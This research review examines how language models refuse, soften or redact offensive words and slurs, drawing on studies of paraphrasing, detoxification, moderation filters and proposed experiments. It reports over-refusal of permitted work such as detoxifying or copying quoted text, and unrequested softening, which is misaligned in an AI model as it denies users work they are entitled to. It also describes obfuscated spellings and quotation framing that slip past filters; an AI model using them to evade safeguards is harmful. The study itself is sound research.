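Models avoid offensive words at rates that vary widely by task, so no single figure predicts what a chatbot will do with the landlord's letter. The studies closest to this case asked models to paraphrase offensive sentences, clean up hate speech, swear on instruction, or judge whether a slur was hostile. One study asked models to repeat a text, as a historian would, but the researchers looked for passages without swear words.

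### Softening in paraphrases

Ferrara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, paraphrase the web sentences they had collected for their lexicon, running each sentence three times. The sentences spelled out the offensive expressions in full, and the instruction did not mention tone. The model refused outright in only 232 of 70,041 attempts (0.33 percent), so counting only refusals would have shown almost no avoidance.

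To check whether the paraphrases softened the language, ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics classified 1,250 original sentences and one paraphrase of each as formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) or taboo (4). They did not know which sentences were paraphrases.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases that stayed in that class | Average change on the four-point scale |
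|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

Some of this pattern would appear even if the model changed nothing. A sentence in the top class can only move down, so any inconsistency among the experts would look like softening. But the same inconsistency should push polite sentences up, and they rose by only 0.16. A statistical test also clearly showed that upward and downward moves did not balance out.

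The results give no sign that GPT-4o-mini softened slurs more than profanity. Slurs belong mainly to the derogatory class and obscenity to the taboo class, and taboo sentences dropped further. They also had more room to drop, but they still dropped by a larger share of the possible amount (57 percent, against 44 percent for derogatory sentences). One printed example suggests the opposite. The original addressed someone with the anti-gay f-word in a question about HIV and oral sex. All three paraphrases removed the slur, but one kept the vulgar phrase for oral sex.

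Paraphrasing requires new words, and a slur may have no equally offensive synonym, so these results don't show that the model would alter a letter it had been told to copy. Ferrara and colleagues also did not separate sentences that used a slur from those that mentioned one.

Ferrara and colleagues had six small open models classify the same sentences, and the best matched the experts only 52 percent of the time. By the labels of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, taboo sentences fell by only 0.60 points, about a third of the drop the experts found, so a team relying on that model would have greatly underestimated the softening.

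### Refusals to clean up hate speech

Detoxifying a text means removing its abuse while keeping its point. The request is harmless even when the text is not, so researchers call a model's refusal to do it a false refusal. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to detoxify roughly 47,000 toxic posts from three English datasets. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined, or if it did the task but added moral advice.

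Refusal rates ranged from 2.7 percent for Qwen3 30B on one set of tweets to 32.5 percent for Mixtral on HateXplain, the hate speech dataset that Muhumuza and colleagues used to study disagreement. GPT-4o-mini refused 11.78 percent of the HateXplain posts, about 36 times its rate in the paraphrase study. The comparison is rough because Ferrara and colleagues counted only direct refusals and included some mild slang, but the gap is large enough to show that a refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the task.

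Another model, Phi-4, identified the refusals. On 200 test answers, it agreed with the consensus of two people 87 percent of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 94.5 percent of the time. These errors matter most for the lowest refusal rates, since a few mistaken flags could double a rate of 2.7 percent.

Im and colleagues also examined whether models refuse because of a text's meaning or its swear words. The refused posts generally had higher toxicity scores than the average post in their dataset. Only about 20 percent of the refused posts from HateXplain contained a swear word, compared with about 50 and 60 percent of those from the other two datasets. Im and colleagues conclude that swear words matter less than meaning.

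These percentages don't show whether swearing affects refusals, because the paper does not clearly give the share of all posts that contain swear words. If a model refuses 1,200 of 12,000 posts, and 240 of the refused posts (20 percent) contain a swear word, then posts with swear words are refused more often than other posts only if fewer than 20 percent of all the posts contain one.

| Posts with a swear word in the whole dataset | Refusal rate with a swear word | Refusal rate without one |
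|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 240 of 1,200 (20%) | 960 of 10,800 (9%) |
| 4,800 | 240 of 4,800 (5%) | 960 of 7,200 (13%) |

Swearing more than doubles the refusal rate when 1,200 posts contain it, but when 4,800 do, posts with swear words get fewer refusals than the rest.

The toxicity scores do not isolate meaning either. They came from a classifier given the same words as the model, and such classifiers can give high scores to harmless text with a reclaimed slur. Phi-4 also labeled which posts contained swear words, and the paper does not report slurs separately. The study therefore does not show whether the n-word by itself would make a model refuse. Length and grammatical complexity are unlikely to explain the refusals, since the refused posts were about as long and as complex as the others.

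Refusals also varied with the target of the abuse. Im and colleagues divided each category's share of the refusals by its share of the dataset, so a ratio of 1 means that models refused that category at the average rate. Across models, the ratio averaged about 1.6 for nationality, 1.5 for religion and 0.8 for gender and sex. A test that used only misogynist insults might therefore underestimate how often models refuse other kinds of abuse.

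Five of the smaller models also received posts in other languages. Refusal rates were mostly lower than in English, but Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40 percent of the Spanish posts. The datasets differ in content as well as language, so Spanish itself may not be the cause.

### Requests that differ only in the group named

A more controlled way to study the effect of the target is to change only the group. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as a request for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs in technology firms. They filled each template with each of 41 group names and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ACL published their paper in July 2026, but all three models date from 2024.

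Here a refusal is the right answer, so a lower refusal rate means less protection for the group. The models generally refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims. They refused less often for men, women, Americans, Canadians, the French and Taoists. For GPT-4o, however, the differences by gender were not statistically significant. When a prompt combined a transgender identity with a nationality or religion for which models seldom refused, the refusal rate was often well above the rate for that nationality or religion alone.

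The evidence on full refusals is better than the evidence on partial ones. A keyword search identified about 72 percent of the responses as refusals, and each model then classified the rest of its own answers. Compared with human labels, this method scored about 98 out of 100 on full refusals but only about 55 on partial refusals and on compliance. Partial refusals are hard to tell from compliance because they also do what the user asked and only add a disclaimer.

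These results help explain the detoxification results. Im and colleagues found few refusals for gender overall, but that category may include both women, whom the models in the other study protected less, and transgender people, whom they protected more. Averages by nationality could similarly hide the difference between Mexicans and Canadians.

The templates named groups in ordinary terms and included no slurs. A model that reacts strongly to "Mexicans" in a hostile request might not react to an anti-Mexican slur in an old letter. But since refusals depend on the target group, a team that tests only the n-word should not assume its result holds for slurs against other groups.

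### Swearing on instruction

Patel and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Mistral, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, ranging in size from 7 billion to 141 billion parameters. Each of their *SweEval* prompts tells the model to include a particular swear word in a piece of writing. Reviewers then checked by hand whether each answer both completed the task and contained swear words. Patel and colleagues call the share that did both the "harmful rate", although a customer who wanted a furious complaint might consider such an answer a success.

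The 13 published rates for English swear words range from 19 percent for Qwen 2.5 14B to 72 percent for the second version of Mistral 7B, and average 46 percent. For Marathi words in the same English prompts, the average is 74 percent. Patel and colleagues suggest that models recognize English swear words more reliably and so avoid them more. That is plausible, but the English and Marathi lists may also differ in severity, and nobody tested whether the models knew what the words meant.

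The alphabet also made a difference. When the researchers wrote the Hindi words in Latin letters instead of the usual Devanagari script, the average rose from about 62 percent to just over 70 percent, and the figure for the smaller Llama 3 model rose from 34 to 64 percent. Since the words were the same, the models must have been reacting partly to the script. This is good evidence that changing the spellings in a test can change the result, though it does not show what asterisks would do.

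Patel and colleagues report that models swore more often in formal contexts, such as business proposals, than in informal ones. But they compare counts rather than rates, and 75 of the 109 prompts were formal. In English, the share of answers with swearing was nearly equal, at 47 percent for formal prompts and 44 percent for informal ones. In Hindi, it was higher for informal prompts, at 65 percent compared with 60 percent for formal ones.

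Model size had no consistent effect. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used the English words in 67 percent of its answers, compared with 33 percent for the 8-billion version, but the larger Qwen model swore less than the smaller one.

Patel and colleagues group the remaining answers together, whether the model declined, wrote something irrelevant or left out the swear word, so not all of them are refusals. A model with a rate of 46 percent might have refused the other 54 percent of requests or softened its answers to them without saying so, and a user would experience these very differently.

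### Judging reclaimed and quoted slurs

Moderation systems can keep offensive words from readers even when a model would write them. Chance and Chang tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and one trained on WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard). Each either classified the slur in each of 300 posts as reclaimed or derogatory, or gave a safety verdict that the researchers converted into one of those labels.

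They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the systems agreed with the majority of the community's annotators. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the highest was 0.04.

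Accuracy figures can make the models look better than they are, because about 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses and a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only after the researchers gave them definitions of the two labels. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful and had an overall accuracy of 37 percent. Its makers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts, which may explain some of its errors.

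Part of the low agreement comes from the test itself. The annotators barely agreed with one another about the n-word, so no system could have matched their majority very reliably. The researchers also told the annotators to suppose that the author of a post belonged to the targeted group, but the basic prompt didn't tell the models this. A post that is friendly from a member of the group can be abusive from an outsider, so a model that guessed the author was an outsider could disagree with the annotators without misreading the words.

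The prompt with definitions also told models to assume that the author belonged to the group. It improved results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3 and the WildChat model. Because the prompt added the definitions and the author's identity together, the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

The change to ShieldGemma was instead a sentence in its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system mostly became more lenient, so it may miss more real abuse.

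Quotation is a separate problem from reclamation and is closer to the historian's problem. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 mistook a fifth of mentions for uses, as described earlier. They also report, in their paper's full title, that "teaching the distinction helps". The mixed results with definitions of reclaimed slurs suggest that developers should still check each model after teaching it, since the same instruction can help one model and harm another.

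### Counterspeech with and without a safety instruction

Avoidance can also make a model's work vaguer. Counterspeech is a reply that argues against a hateful message, and it often has to address the message's exact claims. *Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) studied how safety measures affect the counterspeech written by Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. The researchers prepared 227 hateful arguments from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and had the model answer each with and without a paragraph telling it to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content.

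Seventeen volunteers then rated a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. For cogency (the amount and logic of the supporting arguments), replies written without the safety paragraph scored 3.377 and those written with it scored 3.043. The volunteers rated the two sets about equally polite and suitable, and an automated safety check scored them nearly the same. In one example, the reply written with the safety paragraph mainly condemned the message and called for a more just society, while the reply written without it disputed the claim that Black people are uncivilized.

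The difference in cogency had a p-value of 0.017, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the volunteers rated four qualities, and a strict correction for four comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The result is therefore suggestive, and it comes from one small model. Developers now build most safety behavior into a model during training, which could have a larger or smaller effect than an added paragraph.

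Bonaldi and colleagues chose the first version of Mistral 7B because the second seemed to have safety training that its documentation didn't mention. On 113 unsafe prompts, the first version gave unsafe replies to 56.6 percent and the second to 17.7 percent. A team that reports testing "Mistral 7B" without a version number therefore omits a detail that could considerably change its results.

### The closing of Perspective API

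A different problem for old toxicity scores is that Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is closing. Chance and Chang refer to its "expected sunset" and quote its makers, who say on its website that they are setting their "sights on new challenges" as AI capabilities evolve.

The scorer runs on the company's computers, so researchers cannot keep a copy. Once the service shuts down, nobody will be able to score a new text on the same scale. Im and colleagues used a toxicity classifier that anyone can download, so another team could run it again years later, even if its makers stopped supporting it.

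Other researchers can still use saved scores to recalculate an average or try a different cutoff. But if a paper reported only that 8 percent of a model's answers were toxic, nobody will be able to check that figure with the original tool or add a newer model to the comparison.

Switching to another classifier does not solve the problem, because classifiers score the same text differently, as *SLAyiNG* showed with queer slang. If an old chatbot scored 8 percent with Perspective and a new one scores 5 percent with Perspective's replacement, the new chatbot may be no less toxic.

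While Perspective is still available, researchers could use it and a replacement to score the same large set of texts. The set should include many posts with each important slur, since two classifiers may agree on ordinary insults but differ on the n-word. A later team could then estimate how Perspective would have scored similar texts, though only on average.

The loss of Perspective matters more for comparisons over time than for the quality of new research. Chance and Chang found it among the weaker performers on reclaimed slurs, so a new study of reclaimed language would need a better tool anyway.

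### Newer models and exact repetition

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, a task that closely resembles transcription. Their system resends the requests every two weeks and publishes the results, so it can detect changes that a single test would miss.

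Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. This suggests that exact repetition causes few refusals by itself. But Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its neutral style should contain few curse words, so their figures are a baseline for clean text. If a chatbot refused to repeat 15 percent of old letters that contained slurs, the difference from that baseline would show roughly how much the slurs and hostile content raised the refusal rate.

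Refusals also changed over time under the same model name. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues noticed that both changes coincided with political events but did not establish a cause. A test of slurs should therefore report the dates it ran as well as the model's exact version.

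GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model in any of these studies, and it is more than a year old. Only some of the studies gave the model a slur or swear word.

| Study | Newest models tested | Offensive words in the test | Used or mentioned | Written form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Slurs and profanity | Not separated | In full |
| Im and colleagues | Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 27B | Whatever the toxic posts contained | Mostly used | Apparently in full |
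| Khorramrouz and Levy | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | None required, only names of groups | Neither | Does not apply |
| Patel and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | 25 swear words per language | Used | In full, in two scripts for Indian languages |
| Chance and Chang | GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation | Three slurs | Mostly used, some quoted | Apparently in full |
| Bonaldi and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Whatever the hateful arguments contained | Used | Mostly in full |
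| Dai and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek | Few, by design | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish use from mention, but not whether a model would write a quoted slur. To test the historian's problem directly, researchers could ask a model to copy a letter containing a slur and to write a new insult using the same slur, then count refusals, softening and redaction separately for each request.

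### What developers' published rules allow

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, described earlier, appears to allow an exact transcription of the landlord's letter, which makes it the clearest published answer to the historian's question. None of these studies tested such a transcription, but in paraphrases written before that version came out, GPT-4o-mini softened the supplied text without being asked to.

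The rules for moderation tools are less specific about quotation. Chance and Chang reproduce OpenAI's definition of hate for Omni-Moderation, which covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" against listed groups. A historian who quotes the landlord does none of these things, so the letter should pass if it comes with suitable commentary. Google's policy for ShieldGemma prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A quoted slur in a critical history fits neither part well, so the policy doesn't make clear how the system should classify it.

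WildGuard's documentation lists a category for toxic language and hate speech but does not define it, and the model's verdicts do not include a category. A historian whose page it blocked could not tell whether the slur, the landlord's threats or something else caused the block.

A system may not follow its policy even when the policy is clear. LlamaGuard 3's policy should allow reclaimed slurs, but in Chance and Chang's test the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay f-word at high rates, usually as hate. Policies can also change quickly. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI revised its policies in February 2025 to give more weight to "intellectual freedom", so a refusal recorded in 2024 may reflect a rule that the company has since dropped.

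## Whether the norms bias those findings

Every figure on word avoidance is an average over the words, sentences and answers that researchers chose to count. Content norms can distort that average by leading researchers to leave out words, disguise words in prompts, discard refusals or score refusals wrongly. The evidence for these effects varies. An effect is measured if researchers have compared results with and without the practice, inferred if it follows from separate measurements, and conjectural if it is only plausible.

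### How leaving out words changes an average

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot avoids offensive words when it transcribes old letters. Let w be any word that the team's claim covers. The avoidance rate a(w) is the share of transcriptions in which the chatbot refuses to transcribe w, softens it or redacts it. T(w) is 1 if the team tests the word and 0 if it doesn't.

E[a] is the average of a(w) over all the words, which is the figure the team wants. P(T=1) is the team's coverage, the share of words it tests. Cov(a,T), the covariance of a and T, is positive if the chatbot avoids the tested words more than the untested ones and negative if it avoids them less.

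The team can only average over the words it tested, which gives E[aT] / P(T=1), because multiplying by T removes the untested words from the sum. The bias is this figure minus the true average:

Bias = E[aT] / P(T=1) − E[a]

= (E[aT] − E[a] × P(T=1)) / P(T=1) = Cov(a,T) / P(T=1)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, E[aT] − E[a] × E[T]. Since T is always 0 or 1, its average E[T] equals P(T=1).

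For an invented example, take ten words with avoidance rates of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Words the team tests | Coverage | Average avoidance | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 0.38 | 0 |
| The seven least avoided | 70% | 0.17 | −0.21 |
| The three most avoided | 30% | 0.87 | +0.49 |
| Four from across the range (0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9) | 40% | 0.40 | +0.02 |

If the team leaves out the three most avoided words, the covariance is 0.12 − 0.38 × 0.7, or −0.146, and dividing by 0.7 gives an error of −0.21. If it tests only those three, the covariance is +0.146, and dividing by 0.3 gives a much larger error of about +0.49. The four words from across the range give the smallest error despite their low coverage, so a short list can work well if the team chooses words without regard to how offensive they are.

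Comparisons between models can be biased in the same way. Suppose two chatbots treat the seven milder words identically, but one always avoids the three severe words and the other never does. A test of the seven words would show a tie, while a test of all ten would show a gap of 30 percentage points.

When a team reports what share of the words it tested, readers can work out how far off the average could be. If it tested seven of ten words and found an average of 0.17, the true average for all ten is between 0.12, if the chatbot never avoids the other three, and 0.42, if it always does. For a test of three slurs out of several hundred, the range is too wide to be useful.

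The formula applies whatever the reason for the omission, so a biased average alone is not evidence that a content norm changed the list.

### Missing slurs and notorious slurs

Tests may underestimate avoidance because some widely used resources leave out severe words, as HolisticBias leaves out slurs, and Ferrara and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini softened severe sentences more than mild ones. Their results suggest how large the underestimate could be. If a test had equal numbers of sentences from their four classes, from polite to taboo, paraphrasing would lower the average score by 0.70 points on their four-point scale. Without the taboo sentences, the drop would be 0.36 points, about half as large.

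This effect is inferred, since nobody has run the same avoidance test with and without the severe words. The inference also depends on its second part, for which the evidence comes from one small model that was paraphrasing text rather than copying it.

The best argument that these norms don't bias findings is that researchers can test a prompt without printing it. Ferrara and colleagues tested 599 expressions but printed only a few, and HateCheck stars out slurs in the paper but not in its test cases. A rule against printing offensive words therefore doesn't force researchers to test milder ones. It could still have that effect if researchers expect reviewers or employers to object to the test itself, but there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

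Testing only notorious slurs can cause the opposite error. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, a chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch. Before the main filter runs, a separate check blocks certain words outright. With the filter for race, ethnicity and religion turned off, this check accounted for 37.4 percent of the hate against Black people that AutoMod caught, but only 6.1 percent of the hate against Jews and 8.6 percent of the hate against Muslims. The researchers suspect the n-word explains the difference, because it was so common in the blocked messages.

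AutoMod caught only 22 percent of the hate across four datasets of hateful and harmless text, but a test using the n-word alone would suggest that it is good at catching racist abuse. This contrast comes close to measuring the error from testing one famous word on this filter, though the error is still only inferred for chatbots. Even the three notorious slurs that Chance and Chang tested produced quite different results.

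If a claim is about how words are used rather than about the words themselves, E[a] should weight each word by how often people write it. A test of only the most common slurs may then be nearly right. This is a good defense of short lists in moderation studies, but a weaker one in a study of old letters.

Very short lists are unreliable even without bias. If avoidance rates in a large set of words varied as much as in the invented example, the average for three words picked at random would typically be off by about 20 percentage points. A surprising result from three slurs may therefore be due to chance rather than norms.

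### Dropped refusals as missing data

Researchers who study softening often need a completed text to examine, so they may exclude refusals. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 sentences, refuses 20 and softens 40 of the other 80. It has softened 50 percent of the outputs it completed but avoided the offensive word in 60 percent of all cases. A reader who mistakes the first figure for the overall avoidance rate will underestimate that rate by ten percentage points.

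The larger danger is in comparing words, because a model may refuse some words much more often than others. The invented results below cover 100 sentences containing each word.

| Word | Refused | Softened | Kept | Softened, as a share of completed outputs | Avoided, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild swear word | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Slur | 80 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 88% |

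The chatbot avoids the slur far more often than the swear word overall, but among completed outputs it appears to treat the slur more leniently. The 20 slur sentences it completed are probably the least objectionable by its standards. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, because the chance that a result is missing depends on what the result would have been.

The team can only give a range for how often the chatbot would have softened the text if it had never refused. In the first example, the chatbot softened 40 of 100 sentences and refused 20. It might have softened anywhere from none to all of those 20, so the answer is between 40 and 60 percent. For most purposes the team doesn't need this figure, because the historian who gets a refusal has no transcription, and the team can report refusals as a result rather than treat them as missing data.

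Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured how dropping refusals affects tests for bias against groups. They asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example how the model would feel about renting a room to such a person. Only Llama 3.1 refused any requests, 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. A standard analysis would have deleted these refusals before measuring bias, and so missed that the model refused requests about North Koreans much more often.

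A program that counts refusals can also miss some. Kashif and colleagues found that theirs initially missed 20 because the model had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the program searched for a straight one. All 20 were about North Koreans, so the error reduced the measured ratio between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15. A team that counts refusals to transcribe the landlord's letter could make the same mistake, so it should read a sample of the answers its program classed as completed.

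The effect of dropping refusals has been measured for group bias but only inferred for offensive words, because the group-bias prompts contained no slurs and one model produced all the refusals. The best argument against a bias from dropped refusals is that, in the leading study of softening, GPT-4o-mini refused so few paraphrases that counting every refusal as avoidance would raise the avoidance rate by at most a third of a percentage point. Dropped refusals matter far more in tasks such as detoxification, where some models refuse a fifth or more of the texts.

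### Refusals scored as safe

A different problem arises when researchers keep refusals but score all of them as safe. Refusing to write new racist abuse is a good result, but this scoring also rewards a model for refusing to copy a quotation for a historian, which is a failure.

Suppose a test has 100 requests that involve a slur. Fifty are for new abuse, and 50 are for exact copies of old letters. Model A refuses all the requests for abuse and 30 of the requests for letters. Model B refuses all the requests for abuse and copies every letter. If the scoring counts a refusal as safe and any answer containing the slur as unsafe, Model A scores 80 percent and Model B scores 50 percent. But Model A responded correctly in only 70 cases, while Model B did so in all 100.

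Kashif and colleagues found that common scoring tools mostly failed to detect unequal refusals, even when the refusals were kept in the data. Bias-Lexicon, a list of words that indicate bias, had scored the answers about North Koreans 2.16 times as high as those about Americans in the first set of prompts. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 1.95, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated slightly better. Two of the four language models used as judges rated nearly all refusals as unbiased, while the other two flagged almost everything.

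One tool, a dictionary of hurtful words called HurtLex, did seem to detect the problem, because it gave a higher ratio once the refusals were included. The ratio rose because the program split "can't" into two pieces and HurtLex lists "can". When Kashif and colleagues removed that entry, the increase disappeared. A program that searches for offensive words cannot be expected to find harm in a polite refusal, and its output needs a manual check even when it gives the expected result.

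The Twitch audit shows more clearly how a test can miss wrongly blocked mentions. AutoMod let through 84 percent of the harmless examples in the four datasets. The researchers then had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, some educational and some empowering, using 20 sensitive terms that were not slurs. AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. These are not typical error rates, because the researchers picked terms likely to be wrongly flagged. But a test whose harmless sentences rarely contain sensitive words would miss almost all such mistakes.

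Measurements show that some scoring tools treat refusals as good results, and that a filter can block most harmless sentences of a certain kind. The claim that published tests of chatbots hide many refusals of legitimate quotation is an inference, and two objections limit it. Some tests, such as Khorramrouz and Levy's, include only harmful requests, so counting a refusal as safe is correct. Kashif and colleagues also point out that several safety benchmarks already report refusals separately, although these benchmarks assess whether a refusal was justified, not whether some groups receive more refusals.

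A request for offensive language isn't always legitimate just because it asks for a quotation. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can hide their intent by mentioning such language rather than using it. A user could ask for "a quotation from an imaginary racist" to get new abuse. Researchers therefore need to decide which requests deserve an answer before they see the models' responses, and then score refusals of those requests separately from refusals of the rest.

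### Starred words and placeholders in prompts

The print norm of replacing letters with asterisks could also affect results if researchers follow it in their prompts. People who know the word recognize it in "f*ck", but a language model receives different input. Models read text as tokens, which can be as long as a word or as short as a character. A common word may be a single token, while its starred version may split into "f", "*" and "ck". *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that disguised text generally breaks into more and shorter tokens than ordinary text, and that safety filters often miss disguised requests that the model behind them can still understand.

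Replacing letters in an offensive word with asterisks could reduce a model's avoidance, because a filter doesn't recognize the altered word. It could also increase avoidance, though this is conjecture. People who star out a word usually want to avoid printing it, so a model trained on their writing may respond more cautiously to starred words.

No published experiment appears to compare a full slur, a starred slur, a placeholder and a euphemism in otherwise identical requests and measure how often a chatbot avoids the word. Several experiments address parts of the question. In the Twitch audit, researchers took 50 sensitive expressions from hateful posts and tested each in seven written forms.

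| Written form | Messages that AutoMod flagged |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% |
| Respelled to sound the same | 42% |
| With added spaces | 22% |
| With added punctuation | 20% |
| With two or more of these changes | 14% |
| With some letters replaced by asterisks or other symbols | 4% |
| Reversed | 0% |

On average, AutoMod missed almost all slurs written with asterisks. But it caught the n-word in every form except the reversed one, so the average is a poor guide to how it handles the best-known slur. The researchers also had GPT-4o write a different sentence for each form, so the test sentences differed in more than spelling. This probably matters little for AutoMod, which seems to make little use of context, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of a chatbot.

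The closest experiment on placeholders is *Profanity as a cue* (Ye, Song and colleagues, March 2026), which replaced the offensive word in sentences from HateCheck with a tag reading either "mask" or "profanity". Four open language models and two moderation tools then judged whether each sentence was hateful. With the "mask" tag, all the systems became worse at recognizing hateful sentences, and the harmless sentences with swear words caused far fewer false alarms. With the "profanity" tag, accuracy on the hateful sentences fell much less, and in some cases rose slightly.

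A tag such as [SLUR] may preserve some of the offensive word's effect because it indicates that something offensive was there, whereas a blank does not. Part of the loss of accuracy came from changes to the sentences rather than model errors, because a sentence can stop being hateful once the offensive word is removed.

This experiment measured classification, not avoidance, and its instructions told the language models not to refuse. Training may also reduce the change in results for some systems. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) pairs toxic Korean sentences with disguised versions and finds that training on these pairs makes models better at recognizing disguised abuse. A model trained this way might treat "f*ck" and "fuck" almost identically.

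Researchers have measured how the written form of an offensive word affects filters and hate speech classifiers, but its effect on whether a chatbot avoids the word is still conjecture. There is a strong argument that written form has done little to bias studies of avoidance so far, because those that used offensive words mostly seem to have put them into the prompts in full. It could bias a future study that reuses a redacted dataset without restoring the words.

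### Whether the word or the meaning triggers avoidance

All the arguments about omitted and disguised words hold only if the specific word affects how a chatbot responds. If a chatbot reacted only to the overall meaning of a request, the avoidance rate for a given letter, such as the landlord's, would be the same whichever insult it contained, and testing a milder word would cause no bias.

Im and colleagues lean toward this view in their study of hate speech detoxification, though their figures on swear words are not enough to show whether it is right. Another part of the study suggests that the form of the text has a considerable effect on refusals. They used a translation model to put the HateXplain posts into Chinese, asked GPT-4o-mini to detoxify the Chinese version, and translated the result back into English. The refusal rate fell from 11.78 to 1.09 percent.

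If the translations kept the meaning, then meaning alone cannot explain the refusals. But a translation model may replace a slur with a milder Chinese word, which would change the meaning as well as the language. Im and colleagues checked translation quality with automated scores, which can be fairly high even if a few important words are wrong.

The Twitch audit compared words more directly. Researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then flagged all 110. Ye and colleagues instead added a general swear word, such as "Fuck", to the end of harmless sentences. The systems they tested became much more likely to classify these sentences as hateful, and the larger models were affected more. Adding a swear word to sentences that were already hateful made little difference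 to the language models' classifications.

*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) suggests the opposite. The researchers suspected that replies to hate speech received high toxicity scores because they quoted slurs. They removed the quotations, replaced common slurs with "person" and scored the replies again, but the overall pattern hardly changed, probably because few of the replies mentioned hate speech. A slur could greatly affect one reply's score and still barely change the average across thousands of replies without slurs.

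Researchers have measured that single words can change the decisions of filters and classifiers, but have only inferred that they matter for chatbots, which have to write something. With slurs, the word also can't be fully separated from its meaning, because changing "Black people" to the n-word changes what the sentence expresses. Changing the spelling is a better test. Replacing one letter with an asterisk leaves the meaning intact, so a model that treats the two versions differently must be reacting to the form.

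### A paired experiment

An experiment could measure the bias by giving chatbots letters that differ only in the offensive word. To estimate the true average, a team could draw 60 words at random from a large lexicon like the one Ferrara and colleagues compiled. The team would add every word from the published test it is checking for bias, such as HateCheck's 18 slurs. Native speakers would rate how offensive each word is beforehand.

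The team would then write five short letters with a blank that fits any of the words, and fill the blank in five ways.

| Form in the letter | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The word in full | Gives the avoidance rate a(w) |
| First vowel starred | Shows the effect of spelling with the meaning unchanged |
| Placeholder | Shows what happens when the word is gone |
| Euphemism, such as "the n-word" | Shows the effect of naming the word without writing it |
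| Neutral name for the group or person | Shows how much avoidance the rest of the letter causes |

Placeholders can also change the length of the text. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in models' reasoning, replaces a three-token word with three copies of a neutral marker so that everything after it stays in the same position. The team could compare this version with an ordinary [SLUR] tag to check whether length matters. Many words have no recognized euphemism, so a comparison with euphemisms would cover only some of the list.

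Each letter would come with one of two requests, to copy it exactly or to write a new insult with the same word. A model should normally comply with the first and refuse the second, so the team could tell wrongful refusals from proper ones. With 78 words, five letters, five forms, two requests and two attempts at each, the experiment would need at most 7,800 prompts per model.

A program can sort most of the answers, so people would need to check only a sample. The results would then depend less on which annotators are willing to read the letters, which is another possible source of bias, though so far only a conjectured one.

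A model that copies a starred slur exactly hasn't shown whether it would write the word in full. The team should therefore compare the full, starred and euphemistic versions on refusals and unrequested changes, not on whether the slur appears. The team could also ask the model to write out the landlord's word in full, because the correct answer is then the same for all three versions.

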